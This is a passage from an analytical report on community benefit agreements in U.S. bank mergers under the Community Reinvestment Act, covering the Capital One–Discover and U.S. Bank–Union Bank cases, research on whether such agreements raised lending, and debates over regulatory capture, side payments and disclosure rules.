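U.S. Bank announced the agreement on May 9. The California coalition withdrew its objection, and its director, Paulina Gonzalez-Brito, told the Star Tribune that the merger now had "an additive value" for communities. Greenlining, another California advocacy group, had helped negotiate the terms.

The agreement gave the OCC an answer to many of the objections. In its October 14 decision approving the merger, the agency described complaints about branch closures and then listed the branches U.S. Bank had promised to open or preserve. It responded similarly to complaints about mortgages and small-business lending. But it did not make the community plan one of its four conditions for approval, and it noted that the CRA does not require such agreements.

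The settlement did not bring quick approval either. The Federal Reserve's *U.S. Bancorp / MUFG Union Bank Application and related materials* lists two more requests for information in the second half of May, and approval came 158 days after the plan was announced. The OCC had other concerns, including weaknesses in Union Bank's technology and the difficulty of finding a buyer for such a large bank if it failed. In the earlier formula, settling could therefore save U.S. Bank only the part of the delay that the community groups caused.

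The approval came 106 days after the end of June, the latest date in U.S. Bank's original schedule. At $900 million a year in expected savings, the delay could have cost the bank up to about $260 million. The actual loss was probably smaller, since U.S. Bank expected only three quarters of the annual savings in 2023. The communities also had to wait, because the five-year plan would start only after the bank had moved Union Bank's customers to its own systems in 2023, according to U.S. Bank's *U.S. Bancorp completes acquisition of Union Bank*.

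### Capital One and Discover

Capital One announced a much larger plan on July 17, 2024, two days before the public meeting on its purchase of Discover and a week before the comment period closed. It promised more than $265 billion over five years. According to FF News' *Capital One Announces Five-Year, $265 Billion Community Benefits Plan*, the bank developed the plan with the National Association for Latino Community Asset Builders, NeighborWorks America, the Opportunity Finance Network and the Woodstock Institute. Capital One's *Our community benefits plan* says these four groups represent more than 800 nonprofits.

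NCRC took no part and opposed the merger. In a letter to the regulators, it estimated how much of the plan was new. The table gives its figures in billions of dollars. Community development financial institutions are lenders that specialize in poor or neglected areas.

| Commitment | Headline value | Already happening or planned | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards and car loans to lower-income borrowers and communities | 200 | No public data | 0 |
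| Community development loans and investments | 44 | 43.9 | 0.1 |
| Small-business lending | 15 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| Spending with diverse suppliers | 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Money for community development financial institutions | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Philanthropy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 265.2 | | 4.9 |

The size of the increase in community development finance depends on the baseline. Capital One presented its $44 billion target as a large increase on $35 billion. NCRC pointed out that the two banks had already provided $35.1 billion in the four years from 2020 to 2023. At that rate they would provide $43.9 billion in five years without a merger, so the target adds only $144 million. The small-business target is about 16 percent above the earlier level, but five years of 3 percent inflation would raise prices by the same amount.

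NCRC's total is still an estimate by an opponent of the merger. NCRC assumed that none of the $200 billion in card and car loans is new, because no public data exist to check. That assumption is plausible, since Cyprus Mail's *Capital One pledges 265 billion in lending philanthropy* (2024) reported that Capital One had promised to maintain this lending, not to increase it. The years from 2020 to 2023 included the pandemic, so they may be a poor guide to normal lending. Leaving out spending with diverse suppliers, NCRC put the new money at $2.8 billion over five years, about as much as Capital One expected to gain from the merger in 2027 alone. But most of that $2.8 billion is loans, so the commitment would cost the bank much less than this comparison suggests.

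The groups that negotiated the plan defended it. Horacio Méndez, president of the Woodstock Institute, said in American Banker's *Capital One rolls out community benefit plan ahead of merger hearing* that nobody needed a bank "re-packaging existing activity as something new" and that his organization had pushed Capital One to go further. He acknowledged that no one got everything they asked for.

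NCRC also criticized Capital One for requiring groups to sign non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from discussing the plan with other community organizations. By comparison, more than 80 organizations reviewed NCRC's 2021 agreement with PNC. NCRC saw a further conflict of interest in NeighborWorks America's role, because the OCC and the Federal Reserve both have seats on its board. CASA of Oregon, a NeighborWorks affiliate, told the regulators that it opposed the merger and that the national organization did not speak for it.

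Many other groups still opposed the merger. The day after the announcement, 138 organizations urged regulators to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groups Blast Capital One-Discover Deal Despite $265 Billion Plan* (2024). They argued that it would leave financially vulnerable people with fewer credit cards to choose from. NCRC noted that the plan contained no promise on interest rates or on the fees merchants pay when customers use debit cards, and more community lending would not compensate a cardholder whose interest rate went up.

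The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Bank Holding Company* (2025) counts about 6,132 public comments, of which 5,580 opposed the merger or raised concerns and 552 supported it. But 5,152 of the critical comments were nearly identical form letters about competition and financial stability. Without them, there were about 552 supportive comments and 428 critical ones. At the public meeting, about 115 people spoke in favor and 32 against.

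The review was one of the longest in recent years. The Federal Reserve's figures for the first half of 2025 include one merger, involving a firm with more than $100 billion in assets, that took 393 days and drew over 6,000 comments. The Federal Reserve did not name the banks, but the details match this case. Capital One applied on March 21, 2024 (OCC, 2025), and both agencies approved the merger 393 days later, on April 18, 2025. The Federal Reserve attributed the length of the review to the comments, questions about competition, and coordination among agencies.

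Some commenters asked the Board to make the plan a condition of approval. The Board declined, repeating its long-standing view that the CRA does not require banks to make agreements with private groups. It relied on the banks' existing records, including Capital One's "outstanding" CRA rating. The plan may still have helped Capital One by winning public supporters, but approval took another nine months.

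NCRC had less leverage here than in the U.S. Bank case, partly because Capital One could negotiate with other groups. An objector can ask for more when the applicant has no one else to settle with. Once a bank has an agreement with other well-known organizations, a group that holds out can still submit evidence and cause delay, but it can no longer claim that it alone speaks for the community.

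## Checking whether the commitments changed anything

NCRC estimated the new money in Capital One's plan by comparing the bank's promises with past lending. To find out whether an agreement worked, researchers have to compare what the bank went on to lend with what it would have lent without the agreement. They estimate the second amount from banks, places or years without an agreement.

### The comparison that is needed

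Suppose a bank signs an agreement, and its mortgages to lower-income borrowers in one county rise from 1,000 to 1,300 a year. A similar bank that signed nothing goes from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same period. If the signing bank would have grown at the same pace as the other one, the agreement added 100 loans a year:

(1,300 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 1,000) = 100

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Its weak point is the assumption that the two banks would have grown at the same pace without the agreement. Banks usually sign agreements when they are buying other banks, and they may already be expanding their lending at that point. The estimate of the agreement's effect would then include growth that would have happened anyway.

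Some of the 100 borrowers might also have found a loan elsewhere. If other lenders in the county made 60 fewer loans because the signing bank won their customers, the community gained only 40 loans. A researcher therefore needs lending figures for every lender in the area, including the bank that signed.

Such figures exist for mortgages. Since 1990, most metropolitan lenders have reported every application under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, including the decision, the property's location, and the applicant's income and race. Researchers have no equally good national data on other kinds of lending, so almost everything they know about the effects of agreements concerns mortgages. They have largely not tested whether commitments on grants, branches and small-business loans changed anything.

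Most of the agreements that researchers have studied date from the 1990s, when lending to poorer areas was already growing fast. Annual mortgage lending to lower-income communities rose by more than 82 percent between 1993 and 2001, compared with about 53 percent for all mortgage lending (Bostic and Surette, 2004, *Market Forces or CRA-induced Externalities*). Interest rates fell during the 1990s, and credit scoring made it cheaper to assess applicants. Banks covered by the CRA lent more to lower-income communities in their own areas than independent mortgage companies did, but those companies, which the Act does not cover, generally increased this lending faster. A simple before-and-after comparison would count much of this growth as an effect of the agreements.

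There is also good evidence that loans move between lenders in response to the CRA. Examiners treat a neighborhood as lower-income if its median family income is below 80 percent of the metropolitan area's median. *Does the Community Reinvestment Act improve consumers' access to credit?* (Conway, Glaser and Plosser, 2023) compared people in neighborhoods just below this line with people in neighborhoods just above it from 1999 to 2017. Banks made or bought a larger share of the mortgages just below the line, but people there did not owe measurably more. The difference was likely between $725 less debt per person and $850 more, or about 2 percent of the average balance either way. Banks had partly replaced lenders not covered by the Act, particularly by buying loans that others had already made.

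Conway and colleagues studied the Act's everyday incentives rather than agreements, but an agreement that lets a bank count purchased loans toward its target could have the same result.

### Counties with new agreements

Two economists, Raphael Bostic and Breck Robinson, produced most of the evidence on agreements. Their 2002 paper *Do CRA Agreements Influence Lending Patterns?*, published in *Real Estate Economics* in 2003, covers 727 metropolitan counties from 1993 to 1999. They dealt with the problem of shifting loans by counting mortgages from all reporting lenders in a county. They took their list of agreements from NCRC and kept those with a mortgage pledge for an identifiable local area.

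They measured three-year growth in the number of mortgages in each county and tested whether it was faster when new agreements began. They adjusted for population, income and employment, for nationwide year-to-year changes, and for lasting differences between counties. The table shows how many percentage points each new agreement added to three-year growth in conventional mortgages (those without government backing). An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

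| By the end of the period, the agreement was in its | All borrowers | Lower-income borrowers and areas | Minority borrowers and areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.2* | 5.3 | 7.6* |
| Second year | 4.2* | 6.6* | 9.0* |
| Third year | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Bostic and Robinson describe the second-year effect as an increase of roughly 20 percent in the growth rate. If a county's lending would have grown by 21 percent over three years, the agreement would raise that to about 25 percent, leaving the county with about 3.5 percent more mortgages than it would otherwise have had. *Harnessing the Power of Banks*, an advocacy report, states that agreements increased lending to lower-income borrowers and borrowers of color "by up to 20 percent". That figure appears to be a misreading of this study's estimate, which is for the growth rate of lending rather than the amount.

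Lending to all borrowers rose too, so the signing banks were probably not just taking customers from other lenders or diverting loans from richer borrowers. But the increase may not have lasted, because the estimates for an agreement's third year are smaller and could be due to chance.

Bostic and Robinson offer two explanations for this. A bank may want protection against objections only while it has an application pending. Or community groups may watch the bank closely at first and then turn to other problems, so the bank runs little risk if it returns to its earlier behavior. But the third-year estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the second year.

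The result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Counties with agreements were larger and richer, and in the unadjusted data their conventional lending grew more slowly than lending elsewhere. The adjustments also cannot remove the effect of a local boom that coincided with the start of an agreement. Agreements had no detectable effect on government-backed mortgages, which is somewhat reassuring because a general boom should have increased those as well.

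### Lenders that signed

Bostic and Robinson (2003), in *What Makes CRA Agreements Work?*, examined 51 agreements between 1993 and 2001 to see whether the signing banks themselves changed. They counted only mortgages that matched each agreement's target area and population. Many of the banks merged during these years, so Bostic and Robinson combined the lending of merging banks even for the years before the merger. Otherwise a bank could appear to double its lending by buying a rival.

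On average, lenders made 66 percent more qualifying loans a year while an agreement was in force than before it. A few enormous increases produced most of that average. The median lender made only 10 percent more loans, and 45 percent of lenders made fewer.

Their regression, which pools all the lenders and years, gives an estimated increase of about 30 loans a year from a starting level of about 116, but the evidence for this figure is fairly weak. Once they allowed for changes that affected all the lenders in a given year, the clearest increases came in the second and third years of an agreement.

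The effect on lending after agreements expired is less clear. About 61 percent of lenders then made fewer qualifying loans a year than during the agreement, and the median lender cut them by 16 percent. Yet lending stayed about 43 loans a year above its pre-agreement level, according to the regression estimate. Both can be true, since a lender can cut back without falling to its earlier level, and a few lenders with large increases can raise the average. In the published version, *What makes community reinvestment act agreements work?*, Bostic and Robinson (2005) concluded that lending increased with each year of an agreement and that the increase persisted afterwards.

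If the increase persisted, banks may have discovered profitable customers they had overlooked. If it faded, as the county study suggests, banks may have lent more only while they needed community support. The lender study cannot settle the matter, because it has no comparison group of similar banks that never signed.

Bostic and Robinson also tested which terms mattered. Lenders whose agreements included mortgage counseling and technical assistance made about 225 more qualifying loans a year than other signers, while those whose agreements set up a review committee to monitor progress made about 151 fewer. The researchers took this as a sign that cooperation works better than an adversarial relationship.

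That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The regression does not test whether lending rose more after signing when an agreement included a particular term. Large lenders may simply be more likely to offer counseling, and community groups may insist on a committee when they already distrust a bank. A direct comparison of lenders whose lending rose with those whose lending fell gives little support to either finding:

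| Term in the agreement | Share of agreements where lending rose | Share where lending fell |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage counseling and technical assistance | 50% | 47% |
| Review committee | 43% | 32% |
| Additional mortgage-related pledges | 54% | 16% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Review committees were, if anything, more common where lending rose. According to the published version, more research is needed before anyone draws firm conclusions about the committees, so the study gives a negotiator little reason to give one up.

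### Effects on small community banks

An agreement can also affect lenders that did not negotiate it. Small community banks often survive by serving local borrowers whom larger banks neglect, and an agreement pushes a larger bank to compete for those borrowers.

Bostic and Robinson (2004), in *The Impact of CRA Agreements on Community Banks*, studied small banks and thrifts from 1990 to 1997. In counties with an agreement, a small lender made about 10 fewer mortgages a year, or about 40 percent fewer, than it otherwise would have. Its loans to lower-income and minority borrowers fell by similar proportions, and its share of the local mortgage market was about one percentage point lower.

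Small lenders cut their other lending even more, so lower-income and minority borrowers received a larger share of the remaining loans. Bostic and Robinson suggest that these banks may have been protecting their own CRA ratings. They generally found no sign that small lenders turned to riskier applicants to keep their business.

These losses did not necessarily leave borrowers worse off. The county study found more lending overall, and a customer who moved to a larger bank may have done so for a better loan. But an agreement between a larger competitor and a community group hurt the small banks. Agreements may also have been more common where small banks were already losing business for reasons the adjustments did not capture.

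### Lending before a merger

The prospect of a merger review seems to influence banks before anyone objects. *Regulatory Incentives and Consolidation* (Bostic, Mehran, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) examined bank mergers from 1991 to 1995. Banks that made a larger share of their mortgages to lower-income people or neighborhoods in one year were more likely to buy another bank in the next.

Several details favor the explanation that banks were preparing for scrutiny over the alternative that well-run banks both lend widely and grow by acquisition. The pattern held for buyers, whose records regulators and community groups examine most closely, but not for the banks they bought. It was strongest among big banks, which face the most scrutiny, and grew stronger over the period as scrutiny increased.

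This makes the effect of an agreement harder to measure. Suppose a bank usually makes 1,000 qualifying loans a year, raises that to 1,150 the year before it applies to merge, and makes 1,200 after signing an agreement. A comparison with the previous year would show an increase of 50, although the merger process as a whole had added 200. The bank might have kept up the higher level without the agreement, in which case the agreement itself added at most 50.

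### The gap in recent evidence

The most recent study to measure the effects of agreements is *Community Reinvestment Act and Local Governance Contexts* (Casey, Farhat and Cartwright, 2017). It analyzes 14,483 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in St. Louis, where a coalition of community groups formed in 2009 and negotiated 46 agreements. Lenders approved 80 percent of applications from 2007 to 2010 and 90 percent from 2011 to 2014. For minority applicants, the approval rate rose from 61 to 76 percent. Lenders with agreements were more likely to approve applications, although the benefits differed between racial and ethnic groups.

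The two periods are hard to compare because the first includes the financial crisis. Applicants' average income rose from about $75,000 to $92,000, and the share of applicants who were Black fell from 25 to 7 percent (from about 2,400 people to 330). Approval rates may have risen partly because people with weaker finances stopped applying. Casey and colleagues adjusted for several characteristics of applicants and neighborhoods but had no comparison city without a coalition. The share of applicants who applied to banks covered by the CRA also fell from 78 to 62 percent, though one might have expected the coalition's work to raise it.

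No study appears to have measured whether the agreements signed since 2016 increased lending. The totals that NCRC and the banks publish have no comparison group, so they can't show this either. The two sides may also disagree on what to count. According to American Banker's *There's a surprising risk lurking in the details of bank mergers*, KeyBank reported $26.5 billion of activity under a $16.5 billion agreement, while NCRC objected to its including reverse mortgages and loans for vacation and rental homes.

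The older results are a poor guide to these newer agreements. The county study left out national pledges, on the grounds that they were spread too thinly to have much effect on any one county, but many of the largest recent agreements cover a bank's whole territory.

### Whether more lending makes people better off

A mortgage can harm a family that cannot repay it. In a Cato Institute research brief summarizing his 2020 paper, Vahid Saadi argues that the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) contributed to the American housing boom and made the crash worse in the neighborhoods it was meant to help.

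Regulators adopted stricter CRA tests in 1995, which took full effect in 1998. Saadi compared how lending changed after 1998 at lenders covered by the CRA and at other lenders, both in neighborhoods that qualified as lower-income and in similar ones that did not. The covered banks increased their mortgage lending in the qualifying neighborhoods. House prices there rose more during the boom, making homes less affordable, and fell further from 2007 to 2009. The additional mortgages looked only slightly riskier when banks made them, but borrowers fell behind on them considerably more often.

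Conway and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect on delinquency, bankruptcy or credit scores among people living near the income line. If the Act mostly moved loans from one lender to another, it could not have raised house prices much.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the Act increased total lending during the boom. Conway and colleagues averaged over 19 years, which could hide an effect that lasted only a few years. They cite an earlier study by Bhutta that found additional lending in large metropolitan areas in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but not in other periods or places. Such a temporary effect would fit much of the evidence on both sides.

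Bostic and Robinson cite a Federal Reserve survey, published in 2000, in which 82 percent of responding banks said their CRA lending was profitable. But that was well before the crash, and a loan can be profitable for a bank without being good for the borrower. Neither the survey nor the studies of the boom separate loans made because of agreements from other CRA lending, and nobody has followed the borrowers who got a mortgage because of an agreement to see whether they kept their homes.

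### How much harm mergers do

Another objection is that a merger may do the community little harm, so there is little to compensate for. *Does Banking Consolidation Harm Households?* (Brunetti, Harris and Spyridopoulos, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, examined 4,829 mergers between 1996 and 2021 using data on 44 million mortgages. It compared the merging banks with other banks in the same counties for two years before and after each merger. After adjusting for the mix of loans and borrowers, it found no lasting change in interest rates and no significant change in approval or delinquency rates.

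Average rates sometimes rose when a large bank bought a community bank. The community banks had been charging 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more than their buyers, so combining the two sets of loans raised the buyer's average even if neither bank changed its prices. Competition helps explain why prices held steady. The average bank in the study competed with more than 160 lenders in each county where it made mortgages. Borrowers in counties with few lenders are less protected, and the median county had only 50.

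This is strong evidence against assuming that every merger makes mortgages worse. But as Brunetti and colleagues point out, it does not show that every proposed merger is harmless, because they studied only completed mergers that had passed regulatory review. Reviews, and perhaps objections, may have stopped or improved the worst proposals. The study also left out counties where the buyer had no presence before the merger.

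Other research is less reassuring. Brunetti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ratnadiwakara and Yerramilli, which found that mergers can reduce loan approval rates, especially for vulnerable borrowers, and a 2019 study by Nguyen, which found that branch closures reduce the supply of credit. Minton, Taboada and Williamson (2024), in *Is the Decline in the Number of Community Banks Detrimental to Community Economic Development?*, found that mergers of community banks can benefit local economies, but not in underserved or distressed counties. The benefit was also smaller when a large bank bought a community bank and kept no local presence. NCRC (2025) argued in a letter to the FDIC that, without vigorous enforcement, mergers are likely to reduce lending, close branches and raise prices in lower-income communities.

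A bank's CRA record matters even if the merger changes nothing, so compensation is not the only argument for an agreement. But someone who defends an agreement as compensation for the damage a merger will do needs evidence of damage in that market, such as a planned branch closure or higher credit card rates. The average merger in the Federal Reserve paper would not provide that evidence for mortgages.

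### Conditions behind the results

The best-supported finding is that new local agreements in the 1990s probably led to a few percent more conventional mortgages in a county within two years. These agreements were made in a growing mortgage market, during a wave of bank mergers, and in places where community groups were organized enough to negotiate. Because the pledges named a place and a group of borrowers, they could be checked against lending records that the law already required.

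Researchers could produce much better evidence on current agreements by comparing banks that signed with similar merging banks that did not, counting the loans of every lender in the same neighborhoods, and using data that starts several years before the merger to catch any early increase. For grants, small-business loans and branches, the agreement would have to require the bank to publish local figures from before and after signing.

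## Keeping negotiators from being bought or captured

A bank that wants an objection withdrawn can offer better terms to the borrowers the objector represents, or it can offer money to the objector. A benefit that goes to the objector instead of the borrowers is a side payment, and it may cost the bank far less than the lending the borrowers need. A related danger is capture, in which a regulator or representative comes to serve the regulated firm instead of the people it is meant to protect.

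### Adding a third party to enforcement

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's article *Tripartism* (1991) proposed using outsiders to protect regulators from capture. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) defines tripartism as giving a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a unionized factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the government inspector and could bring a case that the inspector declined to bring. At the time, most Australian states had recently adopted something close to this.

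Their argument builds on a game devised by John Scholz, in which a factory emits sulfur. The factory can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or be strict and enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows how much sulfur the factory removes in a year and what this costs.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
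| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the firm and the agency deal with each other only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they deal with each other year after year, each can cooperate until the other stops and then retaliate. This can sustain the better outcome if both care enough about the future.

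This kind of cooperation needs regulators who have wide discretion and know the firm well, but those conditions also make capture easier. The usual safeguards, such as rotating staff or limiting their discretion, make cooperation harder.

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a change in what the agency wants:

captured agency's payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × agency's original payoff

Here α runs from 0 (no capture) to 1 (complete capture). Suppose each side scores its four outcomes from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. If the firm evades and the agency tolerates it, the firm gets 4 and the agency gets 1. If the agency responds strictly to the evasion, both get 2. An agency that weighs the firm's interests equally with its own (α = 0.5) values tolerance at 2.5 and strictness at 2, so it lets the firm evade. With these scores, the agency tolerates evasion whenever α exceeds one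 third.

But some sympathy for the firm can be useful. If the firm complies, the same agency values flexibility at 3 and strictness at 2.5, so it no longer wants to impose needless costs. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture and do not want to prevent it.

A third player, a group that cares only about the sulfur, gets 1 if the firm evades and the agency does nothing. The group can sue to force strict enforcement, which raises its payoff to 2. The firm then also gets 2, less than the 3 it would have received by complying.

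To evade the rules, the firm would have to win over the agency and every group with the power to sue. Suppose evasion saves the firm $1 million a year and winning over each agency or group costs $300,000. Winning over the agency alone would be profitable, but winning over the agency and three groups would cost $1.2 million, so the firm would do better to comply.

The group also has an incentive to demand strict enforcement against a firm that complies, because its score would then be 4 instead of 3. Ayres and Braithwaite describe such zealous groups as their major concern. They hope that a shared expectation of being "fair but firm" will restrain these groups.

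### Groups that others can replace

A watchdog can be captured too, and appointing another body to watch it only moves the problem. Ayres and Braithwaite propose contestable guardianship, which borrows from the economic idea that a company with few competitors may still keep its prices low for fear that a new competitor will enter the market. A group that sells out should fear that its members will replace its leaders or that a rival group will take its seat. For this to work, members and rivals must be able to see what the group has agreed to.

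The threat of intervention can matter even when nobody acts on it. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations could afford to send representatives to only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It declined seats on some others "for the time being" but asked for their drafts and minutes. Those committees knew that it could still intervene.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that their case was purely theoretical and called for practical tests. They also pointed out in a note that few real markets are contestable. A critical review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

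Tripartism's protections are weaker in CRA protests. An objector cannot see the confidential part of a bank's evaluation, has no right to join the regulator's talks with the bank, and can rarely get a court to hear its case. Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism to enforce existing rules, whereas a merger objection is mostly a bargain over new promises.

The most important difference between tripartism and bank merger negotiations is who chooses the negotiator. In the simplest form of tripartism, the state or a council of public interest groups chooses. In a bank merger, the bank chooses which groups to settle with, so competition between groups can work against the community, as NCRC found in the Capital One case. Adding groups makes it harder to buy them all, but also gives more people an opportunity to demand payment.

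### The charge of extortion

Critics of the CRA say that community groups sell their power to delay deals. Macey and Miller (1993), in *The Community Reinvestment Act*, argue that groups can press a bank at its "point of maximum vulnerability", when it has already spent money negotiating a deal and could lose the expected profit. The bank may then find it cheaper to fund an objector's favorite project than to improve its lending generally. A bank that expects to merge has a reason to support influential groups well in advance, as insurance.

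The examples suggest that a good record gave a bank little protection. In March 1991, Manufacturers Hanover announced that examiners had rated it outstanding. Less than three weeks later, it learned that activists were opposing its purchase of 13 branches on Community Reinvestment Act grounds.

In other cases, groups stayed silent or helped a bank. When eleven groups opposed a plan by the Cleveland bank Ameritrust to move two branches, a housing organization that Ameritrust had funded for years publicly praised the bank. When the Federal Reserve rejected a purchase by Continental largely on CRA grounds, the activist Gale Cincotta defended the bank. Her organization had recently received a $20 million loan from Continental.

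Macey and Miller write that most activist groups are reputable and public-spirited, but that they respond to incentives like everyone else. Several bankers told them off the record that some local leaders sought favorable loans for themselves or their associates, though Macey and Miller could not say how often this happened.

Howard Husock made the charge more forcefully in his 2000 City Journal article, *The Trillion-Dollar Bank Shakedown That Bodes Ill for Cities*. His main example was the Neighborhood Assistance Corporation of America (NACA), whose chief executive, Bruce Marks, called himself a "bank terrorist". NACA disrupted banks' annual meetings and sometimes protested at executives' homes. A spokesman called a $3 billion commitment from NationsBank "a preventive strike", as the bank made it well before announcing its merger with Bank of America.

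NACA also arranged the mortgages that banks promised. It expected to close 5,000 the following year and collect a $2,000 fee on each. That would bring in $10 million, roughly its whole annual budget. The fees paid for a real service, but they also made NACA's income depend on the agreements it won.

Phil Gramm, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called the system extortion. According to Husock, the committee estimated that $9.5 billion had paid for the services and salaries of nonprofit groups. That was about 1 percent of the nearly $1 trillion that banks had committed under the Act.

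### The defenders' reply

Michael Barr, a law professor who had directed research on the CRA at the Treasury, accepted that abuses had occurred but argued that critics exaggerated them. *Credit Where It Counts* (Barr 2005) distinguishes grants that help banks make sound loans from grants that merely enrich a group. A group that counsels first-time buyers or helps a bank understand a neighborhood may provide a service worth paying for. Barr also sees nothing improper in banks promising to lend more in poorer areas, since that is the purpose of the Act.

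Barr points out that between 1985 and 1999 only 692 of 92,177 applications subject to CRA review drew adverse comment, and regulators denied eight of those. He also cites NCRC, which analyzed the disclosures that groups had to make from 1999 onward and found that only 0.3 percent of the loans and investments promised in CRA agreements went to groups' operating support.

These figures make it hard to believe that extortion was routine, but they don't refute much of the critics' case. The 92,177 applications included routine matters such as opening a branch, and a bank that paid a group in advance might never face an objection. NCRC and Gramm's committee each had an interest in the results of their own analysis. The two percentages also measure different things, since the committee counted payments for services as well as salaries.

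A small percentage of an agreement can be a large sum for a community group. If 0.3 percent of a $10 billion bank agreement went to operating support, that would be $30 million, about three times NACA's annual budget in 2000. Judging whether such money affected a negotiation would require knowing which groups received it, when, and for what.

Barr also argues that capture is difficult because CRA reviews are public and involve many groups, and because those groups, the banks and the regulators must deal with one another repeatedly. He cites Ayres and Braithwaite in support, but in their theory repeated dealings encourage capture as well as cooperation. A group that expects to need a bank's help next year has reason to cooperate with it, but also to avoid criticizing it.

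### Four different problems

The word "extortion" covers several problems that need different remedies:

| Problem | What happens | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | An objector uses the threat of delay to extract payment, whatever the merit of its objection | The objection ends after a payment, although nobody has answered the facts it alleged |
| Side payment | The applicant gives money or contracts to the objector or its leaders | A grant, consulting contract or cheap loan arrives around the time of the withdrawal |
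| Dependence on donations | A group avoids offending a firm that helps pay for its work | Groups the firm funds stay silent or praise it, without any deal about the application |
| Unrepresentative spokesmen | Negotiators pursue aims that the affected people do not share | Member organizations disagree in public, or the agreement ignores the main complaint |

Each can occur without the others. In 1990 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected to Southern National's purchase of another bank, then withdrew its objection after Southern National agreed to hire more Black employees. This was not a side payment, because the benefit went to workers. But the Federal Reserve had said that the Community Reinvestment Act didn't cover employment practices, and an NAACP official thought the bank was "highly unlikely" to have agreed without the objection. A critic could call this hold-up, though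 a supporter could answer that the bank should have hired more Black employees anyway.

Dependence is harder to identify because it requires no bargain. Cincotta may have defended Continental because of the loan, or she may have known from experience that the bank served poor neighborhoods well. Funding alone does not prove that someone's opinion was bought. The Ford Foundation supported Barr's article, and the Sarah Scaife and Bradley foundations supported Miller's work on the critique, but readers can judge both arguments on their merits. Regulators have more trouble judging a letter that is mainly personal testimony about a bank when they do not know who funds the writer.

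Honest negotiators can also fail to represent the people affected. Capital One's plan showed two warning signs of this. An affiliate of one negotiator opposed the merger, and the plan made cardholders no promise about interest rates.

### KeyBank's supporters

The 2016 merger of KeyBank and First Niagara is unusually good evidence of dependence. While its application was pending, KeyBank announced a $16.5 billion community benefits agreement, whose results it later disputed with NCRC. Opponents had told the Federal Reserve that KeyBank's products were inferior to First Niagara's, and some criticized its lending to minorities.

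For *The Promises and Perils of Community Benefits Agreements* (2020), Allman, Franklin and colleagues obtained the public comments through a freedom of information request and coded all 439 letters by theme. The Federal Reserve had counted 388 letters in favor and 51 against. The researchers found 81 against, including letters from residents worried about lost jobs, worse service and fewer banks to choose from.

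Leaders of nonprofits such as Goodwill and the United Way wrote letters supporting the merger. They cited KeyBank's philanthropy and the millions of dollars it had given their programs, and praised its investment in lower-income communities and communities of color. The published analysis, which covers 438 of the comments, concludes that KeyBank had orchestrated this support. It also reports that community members themselves uniformly opposed the merger.

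This does not prove that the grants bought the letters. A nonprofit that has run a program with a bank's money knows the bank firsthand, and a bank that invests heavily in poor neighborhoods will have many grateful partners. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how the nonprofits viewed KeyBank before it funded them, or how similar nonprofits without its funding viewed the merger.

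Still, the letters came from a skewed sample. The nonprofits had staff and a relationship with the bank, and they had more reason to write than a customer who might lose a branch. Even by the researchers' count, opponents wrote fewer than one in five letters, so a regulator that treated the totals as a poll would have concluded that the community wanted the merger.

### How three rules would treat the same payment

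Suppose a group spends $20,000 on a lawyer and lending data to oppose a bank's merger. The bank, which has $50 billion in assets, then offers the group $200,000 for homebuyer counseling if it withdraws its opposition. The table compares a law that applies to banks now, a broadcasting rule as it would work if regulators extended it to banks, and the OCC and FDIC's July 2026 proposal.

| Rule | Could the group accept the $200,000? | Main condition |
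|---|---|---|
| 1999 disclosure law | Yes | Both sides disclose the agreement, and the group reports how it spends the money |
| Broadcasting rule | No, at most the $20,000 it spent | The regulator must approve the withdrawal |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | The bank gets CRA credit only if the money goes directly to counseling, with no more than $30,000 for overhead |

### Disclosure under the 1999 law

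Gramm wanted broader limits on the CRA, but according to City Journal, the only rule he could get on community groups was that they disclose their agreements. These "sunshine" requirements (12 U.S.C. § 1831y) cover written agreements connected with the CRA under which a bank provides more than $10,000 a year in grants or other payments, or more than $50,000 a year in loans.

Both sides must make the full text available to the public and to the bank's regulator. Each year the group must also account for the money it received, itemizing what it spent on salaries, administration, travel, entertainment and consultants. A group that willfully fails to comply and does not correct this after a warning loses the right to enforce the agreement. Someone who diverts the money for personal gain may have to repay it and may be banned from such agreements for up to ten years.

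Disclosure lets members and rival groups see what a negotiator received, as contestable guardianship requires. But it doesn't stop a group from taking a large payment and withdrawing. It also works only if somebody reads the documents, and Barr noted in 2005 that the banking agencies had not provided comprehensive data on the agreements.

The law also exempts agreements with groups that have not commented on the CRA or discussed it with the bank. A bank can therefore support a charity for years without disclosing it, and the charity, which may by then depend on the money, can later write in favor of a merger. The law does not cover unwritten understandings either.

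In *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC proposed only technical changes to their sunshine rules.

### The broadcasting limit on payments

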